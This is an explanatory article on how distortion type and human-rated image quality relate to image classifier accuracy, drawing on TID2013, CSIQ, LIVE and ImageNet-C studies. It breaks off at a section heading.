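# How image distortion type and perceived quality affect the accuracy of convolutional image classifiers

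## What do perceived quality, distortion type and classification accuracy mean?

A distorted image differs from its original because of noise, blur, compression, a colour shift or some other change. Researchers judge the damage by asking people how good the picture looks, or by checking whether an image classifier, a program that picks one label for a picture from a fixed list, still labels it correctly. These two measures can disagree. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Image Quality Assessment*. In the first, heavy pixelation has wiped out the edges of the clouds above a mountain range. People rated the image 1.40 out of 5, but the model under test still chose "steep peaks" as the subject. In the second, the only distortion is slightly oversaturated colour. People rated the image 4.21, but the model mistook a tentacled spaceship for a jellyfish.

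Li and colleagues tested large multimodal models, object detectors and similar systems, so their pair illustrates the problem but doesn't settle it for classifiers. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, report half of a matching pair for classifiers. Their image scored only 0.315 out of 1 on a standard quality algorithm, but about 98% of a weighted pool of 40 classifiers, 17 of them convolutional, labelled it correctly. These examples leave open whether a better-looking image is more likely to be labelled correctly, and whether the answer depends on the type of distortion.

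### What a convolutional classifier does

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values. Its first layer slides a set of small filters, each a few pixels wide, over the grid. A filter responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's own pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a spot of one colour. Later layers slide their filters over the previous layer's maps of responses, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer turns these responses into one probability per class. Training adjusts the filters until labelled example images get high probabilities for their true classes, without using any measure of how good the images look.

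Most of the experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is the true one; top-5 accuracy also counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment* (Feng and Cai, 2020) tests a version of ResNet-152, a widely used 152-layer network, that reaches 75.92% top-1 and 92.83% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. The convolutional networks that Wang and colleagues list range from 72.39% to 87.46% top-1 accuracy. These networks mislabel roughly an eighth to a quarter of even undistorted photographs, so an error on a distorted image may not be due to the distortion.

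### How people rate quality

Perceived quality is how good an image looks to people. It is usually measured by the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating from human observers. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, describe MOS as an attempt to measure how an average observer would rate a distorted image against the undistorted one. Observers may give a number, choose a word, or pick the better of two images. The LIVE database used five verbal grades, from "Bad" to "Excellent".

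TID2013, the Tampere Image Database, had observers compare images in pairs. Each observer saw two distorted versions of a photograph above the original and picked the one that differed less from it (Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues, 2015, *Image database TID2013*). Each of the photograph's 120 distorted versions was compared with nine others and earned a point each time it was picked. The software paired versions at random for some rounds, then paired those with similar scores, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. One sitting took 540 choices and about 17 minutes. Averaging the points over some thirty or more sittings per photograph gave each version a MOS between 0 and 9.

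A score built this way is relative. Each sitting distributes 540 points over the same 120 images, so the average is 4.5 for every photograph, however well it withstands distortion. A MOS of 6 means that an image ranked above most other versions of the same scene, but not strictly that it looks as good as an image with a 6 from another scene. This is easy to forget when all the scores appear in one scatterplot.

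The averages are fairly stable. The rank correlation between scores from observers in Ukrainian laboratories and scores from observers elsewhere, most of them online, was 0.955, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual observers agree much less. When fifteen people rated 500 images for Li and colleagues, the average correlation between two raters was 0.76. Daudén-Oliver and colleagues dispute some of TID2013's scores. They measured the visibility of Gaussian noise with a different method, in which observers judge which of two pairs of images shows the larger difference, and then looked for the images on which the two databases' scores differed most. In the examples they print, their own scores are closer to what a viewer sees. These are a few selected cases with one distortion type, so they are a reason to distrust small differences in MOS more than the database as a whole.

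### How algorithms estimate those ratings

Collecting ratings is slow, so researchers often substitute a quality metric, an algorithm that estimates perceived quality. A full-reference metric compares the distorted image with its original. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary 8-bit images is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. A drop of 3 decibels means that the squared error has doubled. SSIM, the metric behind the 0.315 above, compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows. A no-reference metric has only the distorted image to work with. Typically its designers extract statistics or network features from images and fit them to human scores. Feng and Cai's metric, for instance, reuses the convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier as its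 feature extractor and learns from TID2013's ratings. (Reduced-reference metrics sit in between and use partial information about the original.)

Quality metrics differ in how closely they match people's ratings. The database's web page, *Tampere Image Database 2013 TID2013, version 1.0* (2015), by Ponomarenko and colleagues, lists the rank correlation of common metrics with MOS. The best, FSIMc, reaches 0.851, while PSNR gets 0.640 and SSIM 0.637. The page also gives FSIMc's results for groups of distortions, using Kendall's rank correlation, which tends to give lower numbers. FSIMc scores 0.792 on a simple group of white noise, blur and JPEG compression, but 0.592 on a group of colour distortions. So a metric's error depends on distortion type, which is also the variable whose effect on classifiers is in question. Even if a metric gives a blurred image and a recoloured one the same score,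 people may find one of them worse.

Drenkow and Unberath (2025) point out in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* that ratings and metrics share another limit, because the raters never have to say what is in the picture. A MOS measures how people judge an image's appearance, and whether the object is still recognisable affects the score only as far as it affects that judgement.

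### The image sets

Four databases with human ratings recur in this literature, along with one large test set that has none.

| Image set | Originals | Distortion types | Strength levels | Distorted images | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TID2013 | 25 | 24 | 5 | 3,000 | Choices between pairs, MOS from 0 to 9 |
| CSIQ | 30 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 866 | Difference scores from 0 to 1 |
| LIVE | 29 | 5 | About 5 | 779 | Five verbal grades |
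| KADID-10k | 81 | 25 | 5 | 10,125 | About 304,000 individual ratings |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 | 15 | 5 | 3.75 million | None |

CSIQ and LIVE publish difference scores, in which a higher number means a worse image. Feng and Cai flip and rescale them so that 0 is worst and 1 is best in every database.

Strength is the setting that controls how heavily a distortion is applied, and it is separate from both rated and predicted quality. Ponomarenko and colleagues adjusted each distortion in TID2013 to give a PSNR of about 33, 30, 27, 24 or 21 decibels. Gaussian blur and a saturation change at level 3 therefore have about the same pixel error, but the procedure does not ensure that they look equally bad.

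Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by distorting ImageNet's validation images. It has fifteen distortion types, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and each type is applied at five strengths. Every image was also saved as a lightly compressed JPEG, so the Gaussian noise images are also slightly compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich collected no quality ratings, so Drenkow and Unberath had to compute quality scores with no-reference metrics to compare quality with accuracy on this set.

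Neither kind of set therefore has both true classes and human quality ratings for its images. ImageNet-C has a true class for every image and 50,000 images for each combination of distortion type and strength, but any quality score attached to it is estimated by an algorithm. TID2013 has human ratings but only 25 images per combination, so one changed prediction moves a percentage by four points. With so few images, the choice of scene also matters. Feng and Cai found a couple of originals in the rating databases whose distorted versions all kept their class. TID2013's originals, 24 everyday photographs and one synthetic picture, also lack ImageNet labels, so there is no official correct class to check predictions against.

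### Accuracy, consistency and Wu–Palmer similarity

For that reason researchers use more than one score for the classifier's output. The network predicts class $f(x)$ for an original image $x$ and class $f(x')$ for its distorted version $x'$, and the true class is $y$. Accuracy is the share of images with $f(x') = y$. Consistency is the share with $f(x') = f(x)$, whether or not the prediction is right. If the network labels a goldfish "brain coral" both before and after blurring, the image counts towards consistency but not accuracy.

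Accuracy and consistency constrain each other only loosely. Suppose a network classifies 76% of the original images correctly and keeps 90% of its predictions under some distortion. Its accuracy on the distorted images could be anywhere from 66%, if every changed prediction went from right to wrong, to 86%, if every one went from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues found that consistency usually exceeds accuracy under mild distortion, as one would expect if the network repeats its original mistakes, and that the two converge as the distortion gets heavier.

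Both scores treat all errors alike. Wu–Palmer similarity gives partial credit for a near miss, using WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a tree from the general to the specific. For two classes $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{2\cdot \mathrm{depth}(\text{common ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

where the common ancestor is the most specific category that contains both, and depth counts the steps down from the top of the tree, with the top itself at 1. Catamaran and trimaran both sit at depth 13, directly under "sailboat" at depth 12, so their similarity is 2·12/(13+13) = 0.92. Feng and Cai use this score to compare the prediction for a distorted image with the prediction for its original, which makes it a graded form of consistency.

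On this scale, even classes as different as a catamaran and a safety pin score 0.50, because both are man-made instruments and share the upper part of the tree. The average also combines how often the prediction changed with how different the new class was. ResNet-152's mean similarity of 0.894 on TID2013 could come from changing about a fifth of its predictions to classes scoring 0.50, or about two fifths to classes scoring 0.75. This difference matters to someone who needs the right label, because the label would change about twice as often in the second case.

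### Linear, monotone and non-monotone relations

Suppose a network is tested on images at five evenly spaced levels of perceived quality, from lowest to highest. The relation between quality and accuracy is linear if each step up in quality adds the same amount of accuracy. It is monotone if accuracy never falls as quality rises, even if the gains are unequal. Accuracies of 10, 50, 70, 74 and 76% are monotone but not linear, because the first step adds 40 points and the last adds 2. Accuracies of 10, 50, 76, 70 and 74% are non-monotone, because accuracy drops from the third level to the fourth even though the images look better.

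Rank correlation picks up this difference. Spearman's version replaces each value by its rank and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. (The formula assumes no ties.) The first series gives exactly 1, however bent the curve. Pearson's correlation, which measures closeness to a straight line, gives 0.89 for the same numbers. The second series has a Spearman correlation of 0.70, so a fairly high value can still hide a reversal.

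In TID2013, the average MOS falls as the distortion level rises for 22 of the 24 distortion types. One exception is contrast change, because its levels alternate between lowering and raising contrast, and observers preferred the raised versions. The other is a distortion that scatters uniform blocks over the image. Its lowest level has more but fainter blocks than the higher levels, and observers cared more about how much of the picture the blocks covered than about how strongly they stood out.

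Drenkow and Unberath want a quality metric whose score falls when accuracy falls, "although not necessarily at the same rate". The relation must therefore be monotone, but it need not be linear. Feng and Cai found that distortion types differ in their effect at similar quality, and concluded that the relation is positive but not linear. That conclusion alone doesn't rule out a monotone relation, in which accuracy never falls as perceived quality rises. To show that accuracy sometimes does fall, a study must compare images directly and find lower accuracy on the better-looking ones.

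## How does accuracy change as a single distortion grows stronger?

The simplest experiment applies one distortion at a time, raises its strength in steps and records accuracy at each step. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran the first large such test on natural photographs. They tested four convolutional networks, already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images, ten per class. The Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet) and VGG-CNN-S each have 5 convolutional layers, VGG-16 has 13 and GoogLeNet has 21.

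| Distortion type | What the strength setting measures | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Encoder's quality parameter | 20 down to 2 | Accuracy falls below about 10 |
| JPEG2000 | PSNR of the compressed image | 40 down to 20 dB | Accuracy falls below about 30 dB |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of the blur, in pixels | 1 to 9 | Large losses even at moderate strengths |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, on the 0–255 pixel scale | 10 to 100 | Similar decline, under 20% on average at 90 |
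| Reduced contrast | Blend between the image and plain grey | 0 to 1 | Less sensitive than to blur or noise, no threshold given |

The JPEG quality range starts at 20 because early runs showed no significant loss of accuracy between 100 and 20. VGG-16 did best under every distortion. As noise increased, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the two shallower networks, and Dodge and Karam suggest that their depth may be the reason.

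As distortion grows, a classifier can mislabel individual images well before its average accuracy falls. In one example, an image of a Persian cat was classified as a "toy poodle" under a blur of 2 pixels and as a "chow-chow" under noise with a variance of 50 (a standard deviation of about 7). This is weaker than any noise in the main experiment.

### Why the curve has a plateau

The typical curve is flat at first, then drops, then flattens again near the accuracy of guessing. JPEG is the clearest case, with almost no loss from quality 100 down to about 10. The plateau comes from the way a classifier picks its label. A distortion shifts the class scores gradually, but the label changes only when another class overtakes the leader. Let $m_i(s)$ be the margin for image $i$ at strength $s$, meaning the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Accuracy over $n$ images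 is then

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,m_i(s) > 0\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the margin is positive and 0 otherwise. The curve stays flat while few margins cross zero, and it is steepest at the strength where most images fail.

The same level of blur can affect some images much more than others. *Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports the probability that a small network gave to the correct class for four images at three levels of blur. For one image, the probability was still 0.99 at the heaviest level. For another, it fell from 0.98 without blur to 0.14 at the mildest level.

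*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that continuously varies the strength of changes such as snow or cartoon style, defines an image's failure point as the first strength at which a model gets it wrong. As long as images that fail don't recover at higher strengths, accuracy at any strength is the share of images that haven't yet failed. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but under cartoon style many occurred at a strength of about 1.5.

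How much of the accuracy curve an experiment captures depends on the weakest distortion it tests. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the accuracy of DeiT-S at all five ImageNet-C strengths, on a 100-class subset. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

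| DeiT-S accuracy (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 72.3 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 19.5 |
| Defocus blur | 63.5 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| Zoom blur | 63.0 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Elastic transform | 75.2 | 67.2 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 62.5 |

With contrast distortion, accuracy follows the typical pattern of a plateau and then a steep drop. DeiT-S loses 3 points between the first two levels and 25 between the last two. With the blurs, even level 1 seems to be past the plateau, and accuracy under zoom blur declines almost in a straight line. A higher level doesn't always make an image harder to classify, since elastic transform, which warps the image locally, lowers accuracy more at level 2 than at level 3. The second network in the same comparison has the same dip, so the cause is probably the settings chosen for each level.

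Moderate blur does little harm to accuracy on some images. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found that accuracy on 40-by-40-pixel pictures of single cells dropped only once blur passed a threshold, with much the same pattern for convolutional networks and transformers. The features that separate one cell type from another are presumably coarse enough to survive some blurring.

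### Why the strength scales do not compare

Dodge and Karam concluded that networks are susceptible to blur and noise but resilient to compression. Part of that contrast comes from the ranges they chose. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ (ignoring pixels that hit black or white), so its PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/\sigma)$. The weakest noise they tested, $\sigma = 10$, has a PSNR of about 28 dB, which is more pixel error than JPEG2000 has at 30 dB, where accuracy was only starting to fall. Noise with a $\sigma$ of about 26 matches the pixel error of the heaviest JPEG2000 setting, and eight of the ten noise levels are stronger than that.

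The other scales are even harder to convert. JPEG quality is an encoder setting with no physical unit. Blur is measured in pixels, so its effect depends on the size of the image. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their heaviest blur had a standard deviation of only 1.2 pixels, but it cut their network's accuracy from 79% to 44%. Relative to image width, that blur is equivalent to 8.4 pixels on a 224-pixel-wide photograph.

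ImageNet-C numbers the strength of each distortion from 1 to 5, but two distortions at the same level can differ in severity. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy starting at level 3, while shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, did so only from level 4.

Comparing networks on the same distortion avoids the problem of units, but which network is more accurate can still depend on the distortion's strength. In the foveation study, a variant of DeiT-S that processes only selected patches is more accurate than the original under mild defocus blur (64.9% versus 63.5%) but less accurate under the heaviest (20.9% versus 25.9%), although the study's text describes the variant as better at all strengths. In *CNS-Bench*, rankings also changed as some of the shifts grew stronger.

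### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Recent studies often report corruption error, which adds up a network's errors over the strengths of one distortion type and divides by the total for a reference network:

$$\mathrm{CE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_s E_s(\text{network})}{\sum_s E_s(\text{reference})}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown for modern networks. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images and scores each network's errors relative to those of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so a score of 50 means half as many errors as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows several features from transformers. Swin and ViT are transformers. The table shows the "base" size of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT.

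| Corruption error (ResNet-50 = 100) | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 29 | 42 | 103 |
| Speckle noise | 34 | 49 | 27 |
| Impulse noise | 46 | 49 | 28 |
| Motion blur | 51 | 62 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 108 | 43 |
| Pixelation | 66 | 102 | 16 |
| Defocus blur | 74 | 81 | 43 |
| Gaussian blur | 78 | 85 | 55 |
| Glass blur | 81 | 90 | 67 |
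| Fog | 91 | 69 | 69 |
| Mean of all 19 types | 57 | 65 | 42 |

Noise and blur were the two big weaknesses in 2016, and newer networks have improved much more on noise. ConvNeXt-B makes roughly a third to just over half as many errors as ResNet-50 under noise, but around three quarters as many or more under defocus, Gaussian and glass blur. It improves more on motion blur. Accuracy on foggy images has barely improved. The newer Swin-B makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed and pixelated images.

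These ratios don't show how many errors remain. ConvNeXt-B improves most on contrast, but the 2026 DeiT-S still had under 20% accuracy at the heaviest contrast reduction.

ViT-B has the best average, but I would be slow to credit the transformer design.

 

Its clean accuracy is 84.4%. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) lists almost the same accuracy, 84.5%, for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and 79.2% for a ViT-B trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. A good deal of the lead in the table may therefore come from training data. Model size matters too, since the smallest ViT in Malik and colleagues' comparison averages 154, far worse than ResNet-50.

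*CNS-Bench* compared networks trained on the same data. ConvNeXt did better than a plain ViT of similar size but worse than DeiT3, a transformer that differs from the plain ViT mainly in its more modern training recipe. On clean images, however, ConvNeXt was more accurate than DeiT3.

Small design choices inside a convolutional network also affect how much noise reduces its accuracy. An early max-pooling step in ResNet-50 keeps the largest value in each small window. Kim and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, and accuracy on noisy test images rose by 0.7 to 15.8 points across all five datasets they tried. Averaging $k$ values divides the variance of independent noise by $k$, while taking the maximum tends to select values that noise has increased.

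The newest comparison, *uTHCD-C* (2026), uses handwritten Tamil characters and scores networks relative to VGG-16, which is set at 1.00. Lower scores are better. ConvNeXt again comes first at 0.75, ahead of Swin at 0.83. GoogLeNet scores 0.98. Two compact convolutional networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, score 1.55 and 1.85 despite clean accuracies above 97%, so high accuracy on clean images doesn't ensure that accuracy falls slowly as distortion increases.

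ConvNeXt can also lose its advantage when the network keeps learning during the test. *Family Matters* (2025) studied such networks on a stream of distorted ImageNet-C images. ConvNeXt and the transformers made far fewer errors than older convolutional networks when the adaptation method hid patches of the image. When the method instead hid coarse, low-frequency content, two ConvNeXt models dropped to nearly chance accuracy once the stream reached defocus blur.

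### How training decides which distortions hurt

If accuracy falls steeply as a distortion grows stronger, the distortion may have destroyed the information needed to name the object, or the network may never have learned to use what is left. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network further on new images, can distinguish between these explanations. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned VGG-16 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had noise or blur of random strength (*Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The scores below are accuracies on 50 ImageNet classes, averaged over the tested distortion strengths.

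| Training images | Tested on noise | Tested on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of three networks | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Across four datasets, training on one of the two distortions raised accuracy on that distortion by 0.20 to 0.39, while accuracy on the other changed little, from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.05.

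Chen and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10 in the same year. Training on blurred images raised accuracy under the heaviest noise from 39% to 59%, and training on noisy images raised accuracy under the heaviest blur from 44% to 53%. Training on JPEG images helped with both. Training on the same distortion used in the test still did much better, reaching 75% for either noise or blur.

The set-ups differ enough to explain some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained a small network from scratch without the usual random changes of contrast, brightness and saturation, so any added variety may have helped. Their heaviest noise had a standard deviation of about 36, compared with 100 for Dodge and Karam. Dodge and Karam's averages therefore include noise strengths at which a modest benefit could easily disappear. Training on one distortion seems able to improve accuracy on another,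 but not reliably, and by less than training on that other distortion directly.

The last row of the table is Dodge and Karam's remedy. They combined three copies of VGG-16, specialised in clean, noisy and blurred images respectively, and trained a small extra network to weight the copies' outputs for each image. The full mixture has about 405 million parameters. Sharing the later layers and keeping the early ones separate cut this to 164 million and scored 0.77 on Caltech101, a set of common objects, against 0.76 for the full mixture. Sharing the early layers instead, at a similar size, scored only 0.60. Most of the adjustment to a distortion evidently has to happen in the early layers.

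Specialised training has since become much more effective. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on a single heavy distortion and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 82.6% under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 128 on the scale of the 2016 experiment. Under a blur of 9 pixels, it was 80.1%. The paper's proposed method first trains the network to reproduce, from a distorted image, the internal features that a frozen copy computes from the clean one. This raised accuracy to 84.6% under noise and 83.9% under blur.

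With 100 classes, the task is easier than the one in 2016, but images with noise stronger than any Dodge and Karam tried still contain enough information to recognise most objects. Recognising them required a separate network for each distortion, which Alexis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

General augmentation aims to avoid that drawback by varying the training images in many ways at once. AugMix, for example, applies random chains of edits and blends the results. It is doubtful that such methods teach robustness in general. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that augmentations did well on ImageNet-C because they resembled its distortions. Mild variation isn't enough either, since two of the four networks in the 2016 experiment had trained with slight colour perturbations and still failed under noise.

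A quality metric can also be used to set training labels. Chen and colleagues used each distorted image's SSIM score as the target probability for its true class, so the network learned to be less confident about worse images. With blur training, this raised accuracy on clean images from 78.1% to 79.8% and barely changed accuracy under the heaviest blur, which went from 75.1% to 74.9%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that the gain from adjusting labels this way shrinks when training already combines several augmentations.

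Large-scale pretraining changes which distortions are unfamiliar to a model. In Kim and colleagues' results, a ViT-B without extra pretraining lost 16.9 points under noise, and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K lost 13.3. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ConvNeXt-B's mean corruption error fell from 46.8 to 43.1 with ImageNet-21K pretraining, but the pretrained version also used larger input images, so the cause isn't certain.

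Image collections scraped from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues found close matches for ImageNet-C's distortions in LAION-400M, one such collection. Large models lost little accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, even when the distortions were strong. A good score on this test may only show that a model was trained on similar images.

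Kim and colleagues found that CLIP models, despite being trained on web-scale data, were unusually sensitive to noise, and traced this to preprocessing. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.27, while many other transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise enters the network almost twice as large. For one CLIP model fine-tuned on pet breeds, switching to 0.5 and the matching offset raised accuracy on noisy test images from 54.0% to 75.6%.

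Li, Klein and colleagues tested large models on six artificial distortions designed to be unlikely to appear in their training data. A very large ViT pretrained on two billion web images scored 99.8% on clean pictures from the 16 classes. It scored 45.2% on mosaics that replaced each small part of the original image with a different picture of similar colour, and 24.6% on images partly covered by patches of other images. Fine-tuning on those exact distortions raised the scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so unfamiliarity with the distortions caused much of the original loss.

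## Do different distortions do the same harm at the same perceived quality?

Blur and compression are measured in different units, so their strength settings can't show which harms a classifier more. Perceived quality can serve as a common scale. If people find a blurred photograph and a compressed one equally bad, but a network mislabels only the blurred one, something other than perceived quality must explain the difference.

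Two studies compare many distortion types at roughly equal perceived quality. Feng and Cai ran a classifier on images that people had already rated for quality. Li and colleagues set the strength of each distortion so that all types should look equally bad, then measured how much the outputs of 30 models changed. Both studies found that some types did far more harm than others, but the most harmful types differed between the studies.

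### Rated images from TID2013

Feng and Cai ran ResNet-152 on the 3,000 distorted images in TID2013 and scored each prediction by its Wu–Palmer similarity to the prediction for the undistorted original. They wanted to know whether performance rises linearly with quality, and whether some distortion types do less harm than others at similar quality.

They drew a density plot for each distortion type, with quality (rescaled from 0 to 1) on one axis and similarity on the other. A density plot represents each image as a small smooth hill and adds the hills together, so peaks show where images cluster. The plots' key lists 21 of TID2013's 24 distortion types.

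Three types of distortion were nearly harmless. Masked noise is hidden in areas where the picture already has a lot of local contrast. Non-eccentricity pattern noise alters small fragments so that they blend in with their surroundings. A mean shift makes the image uniformly brighter or darker. Under all three, similarity stayed close to 0.9 while quality ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Under local blocks and changes of colour saturation, similarity fell as low as 0.3, although quality varied over a narrower range.

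A similarity of 0.3 means the predicted class is far from the correct one. Even "catamaran" and "safety pin" are more similar than that. If two classes are both at depth 13 in WordNet, the depth of "catamaran", a similarity of 0.3 means their closest shared category is at about depth 4, since 2·4/(13+13) = 0.31.

Feng and Cai point out that every distortion type in TID2013 is applied to the same 25 scenes, so content can't explain why one type does more harm than another. Pixel error can't explain it either, because Ponomarenko and colleagues tuned every type to about the same five PSNR values. The strongest distortion, at 21 decibels, is equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is near the weak end of the range that Dodge and Karam tested in 2016. A type that seems harmless in TID2013 could therefore still cause failures at strengths the database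 doesn't include.

How much the types differ is much less certain. ResNet-152's mean similarity over the whole database was 0.894, so the types that stayed near 0.9 are typical, and the low tail for blocks and saturation is unusual. Each type has only 125 images, and the smoothing spreads each image beyond its actual position, so a handful of images could produce a visible tail. Feng and Cai read the plots by eye and gave no averages by type.

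The quality scores in the plots are probably human ratings, as stated in the caption, since the paper's database averages also use human ratings. But the scores are described in the text as "predicted MOS", which could mean that the paper's quality metric produced them. That metric reuses the convolutional layers of ResNet-152, so the quality estimate and the class prediction would then depend on the same filters, and any relation between them would be hard to interpret.

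Similarity to the original prediction is only a proxy for accuracy, and a worse one than usual on TID2013. The dataset's scenes don't come from ImageNet, so some may fit none of the 1,000 classes well. For those scenes, the top class scores only slightly above the next, and a slight distortion can change the label. Low similarity may therefore reflect a weak original prediction, and a few such scenes could account for much of a low-similarity tail.

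Feng and Cai concluded only that the positive relation between quality and performance "is not linear", and then built a detector for images unfit for classification. Their plots probably also show that an image with one type of distortion can look better than an image with another type and still have a worse outcome. If masked noise leaves similarity near 0.9 at a quality of 0.3, any block or saturation image with a higher quality rating and a much lower similarity would be an example. Such pairs almost certainly exist in the data, unless the harmful images are all at the very bottom of the quality scale. But they don't establish that average performance falls as quality rises.

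### Averages across three databases

Averages in the same paper seem to show such a fall. Feng and Cai tested three networks on three rating databases and rescaled all the human ratings so that 1 is best.

| | TID2013 | CSIQ | LIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rated quality | 0.497 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.300 |
| AlexNet, mean similarity | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.767 |
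| VGG-16, mean similarity | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.851 |
| ResNet-152, mean similarity | 0.894 | 0.799 | 0.835 |

CSIQ's mean quality is 0.152 higher than TID2013's, but ResNet-152's mean similarity is 0.095 lower on CSIQ. This gap comes from a minority of images. ResNet-152's median similarity is 1.000 on both databases, so it kept its label for at least half of the images in each. The overall mean on CSIQ is 0.799, so the images whose labels changed must have an average similarity of 0.60 or less.

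The biggest problem with the comparison is the rating scales. TID2013's scores are relative, so their rescaled average would be about 0.5 even if every distortion were barely visible. The 0.497 in the table therefore doesn't measure how good TID2013's images look overall.

CSIQ's average isn't fixed in this way. Larson's *Categorical Subjective Image Quality (CSIQ)* reports that observers rated the images by placing them along a line running across four calibrated monitors. The 35 observers supplied 5,000 ratings, or about six per image. This method let observers put most of the images near the good end. The 0.152 gap between the two databases is therefore a difference between two scales, and nobody knows how the images would compare if the same people rated both sets together.

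The databases also contain different distortions. CSIQ has six types, including JPEG, JPEG2000, reduced contrast, pink noise (noise with more coarse than fine variation) and Gaussian blur, according to Qualinet's *Categorical Image Quality (CSIQ) Database*. TID2013 has 24, including the three that barely affected ResNet-152. A database's average similarity weights each type by its number of images, so TID2013's average would have been lower if it had contained more images with blocks and fewer with mean shifts. Comparing only the types that the databases share would remove this problem, but Feng and Cai don't report such a comparison.

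Even with identical scales and distortions, the averages could reverse without any better-looking image doing worse. CSIQ's ratings are almost twice as spread out as TID2013's, and accuracy tends to stay flat under mild distortion and then drop. Take an invented network whose similarity is 0.9 for every image with a quality of at least 0.4, and 0.6 for every image below that. In one collection, all the images have a quality of 0.5, so mean similarity is 0.9. In another, two thirds have a quality of 0.85 and one third have 0.25. Mean quality is then

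$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.85)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.25)=0.65$$

and mean similarity is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6)=0.80$$

These figures are close to the real ones for the two databases, but in this example similarity never falls as quality rises. The second collection just has more images with quality below the point where similarity drops.

Differences in image content may also contribute to the gap, and they are hard to rule out because the images are versions of only 55 scenes. If every image were an independent test, ResNet-152's gap of 0.095 would be about ten times its standard error, far too large for chance. If all versions of a scene scored alike, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the gap would be only about one and a half times as large. The true standard error lies somewhere between these two values.

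The gap also depends heavily on the network, at 0.048 for VGG-16 and 0.025 for AlexNet. ResNet-152 has the highest similarity of the three on TID2013 and, narrowly, the lowest on CSIQ. LIVE's mean quality is well below CSIQ's, yet VGG-16 and ResNet-152 do better on LIVE, which again looks like a reversal. AlexNet does worse on LIVE, as one would expect if quality helped. With three databases and three networks whose results differ in direction, the table is a good reason to look for a reversal, but it isn't evidence of one.

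### Thirty distortions set to look equally bad

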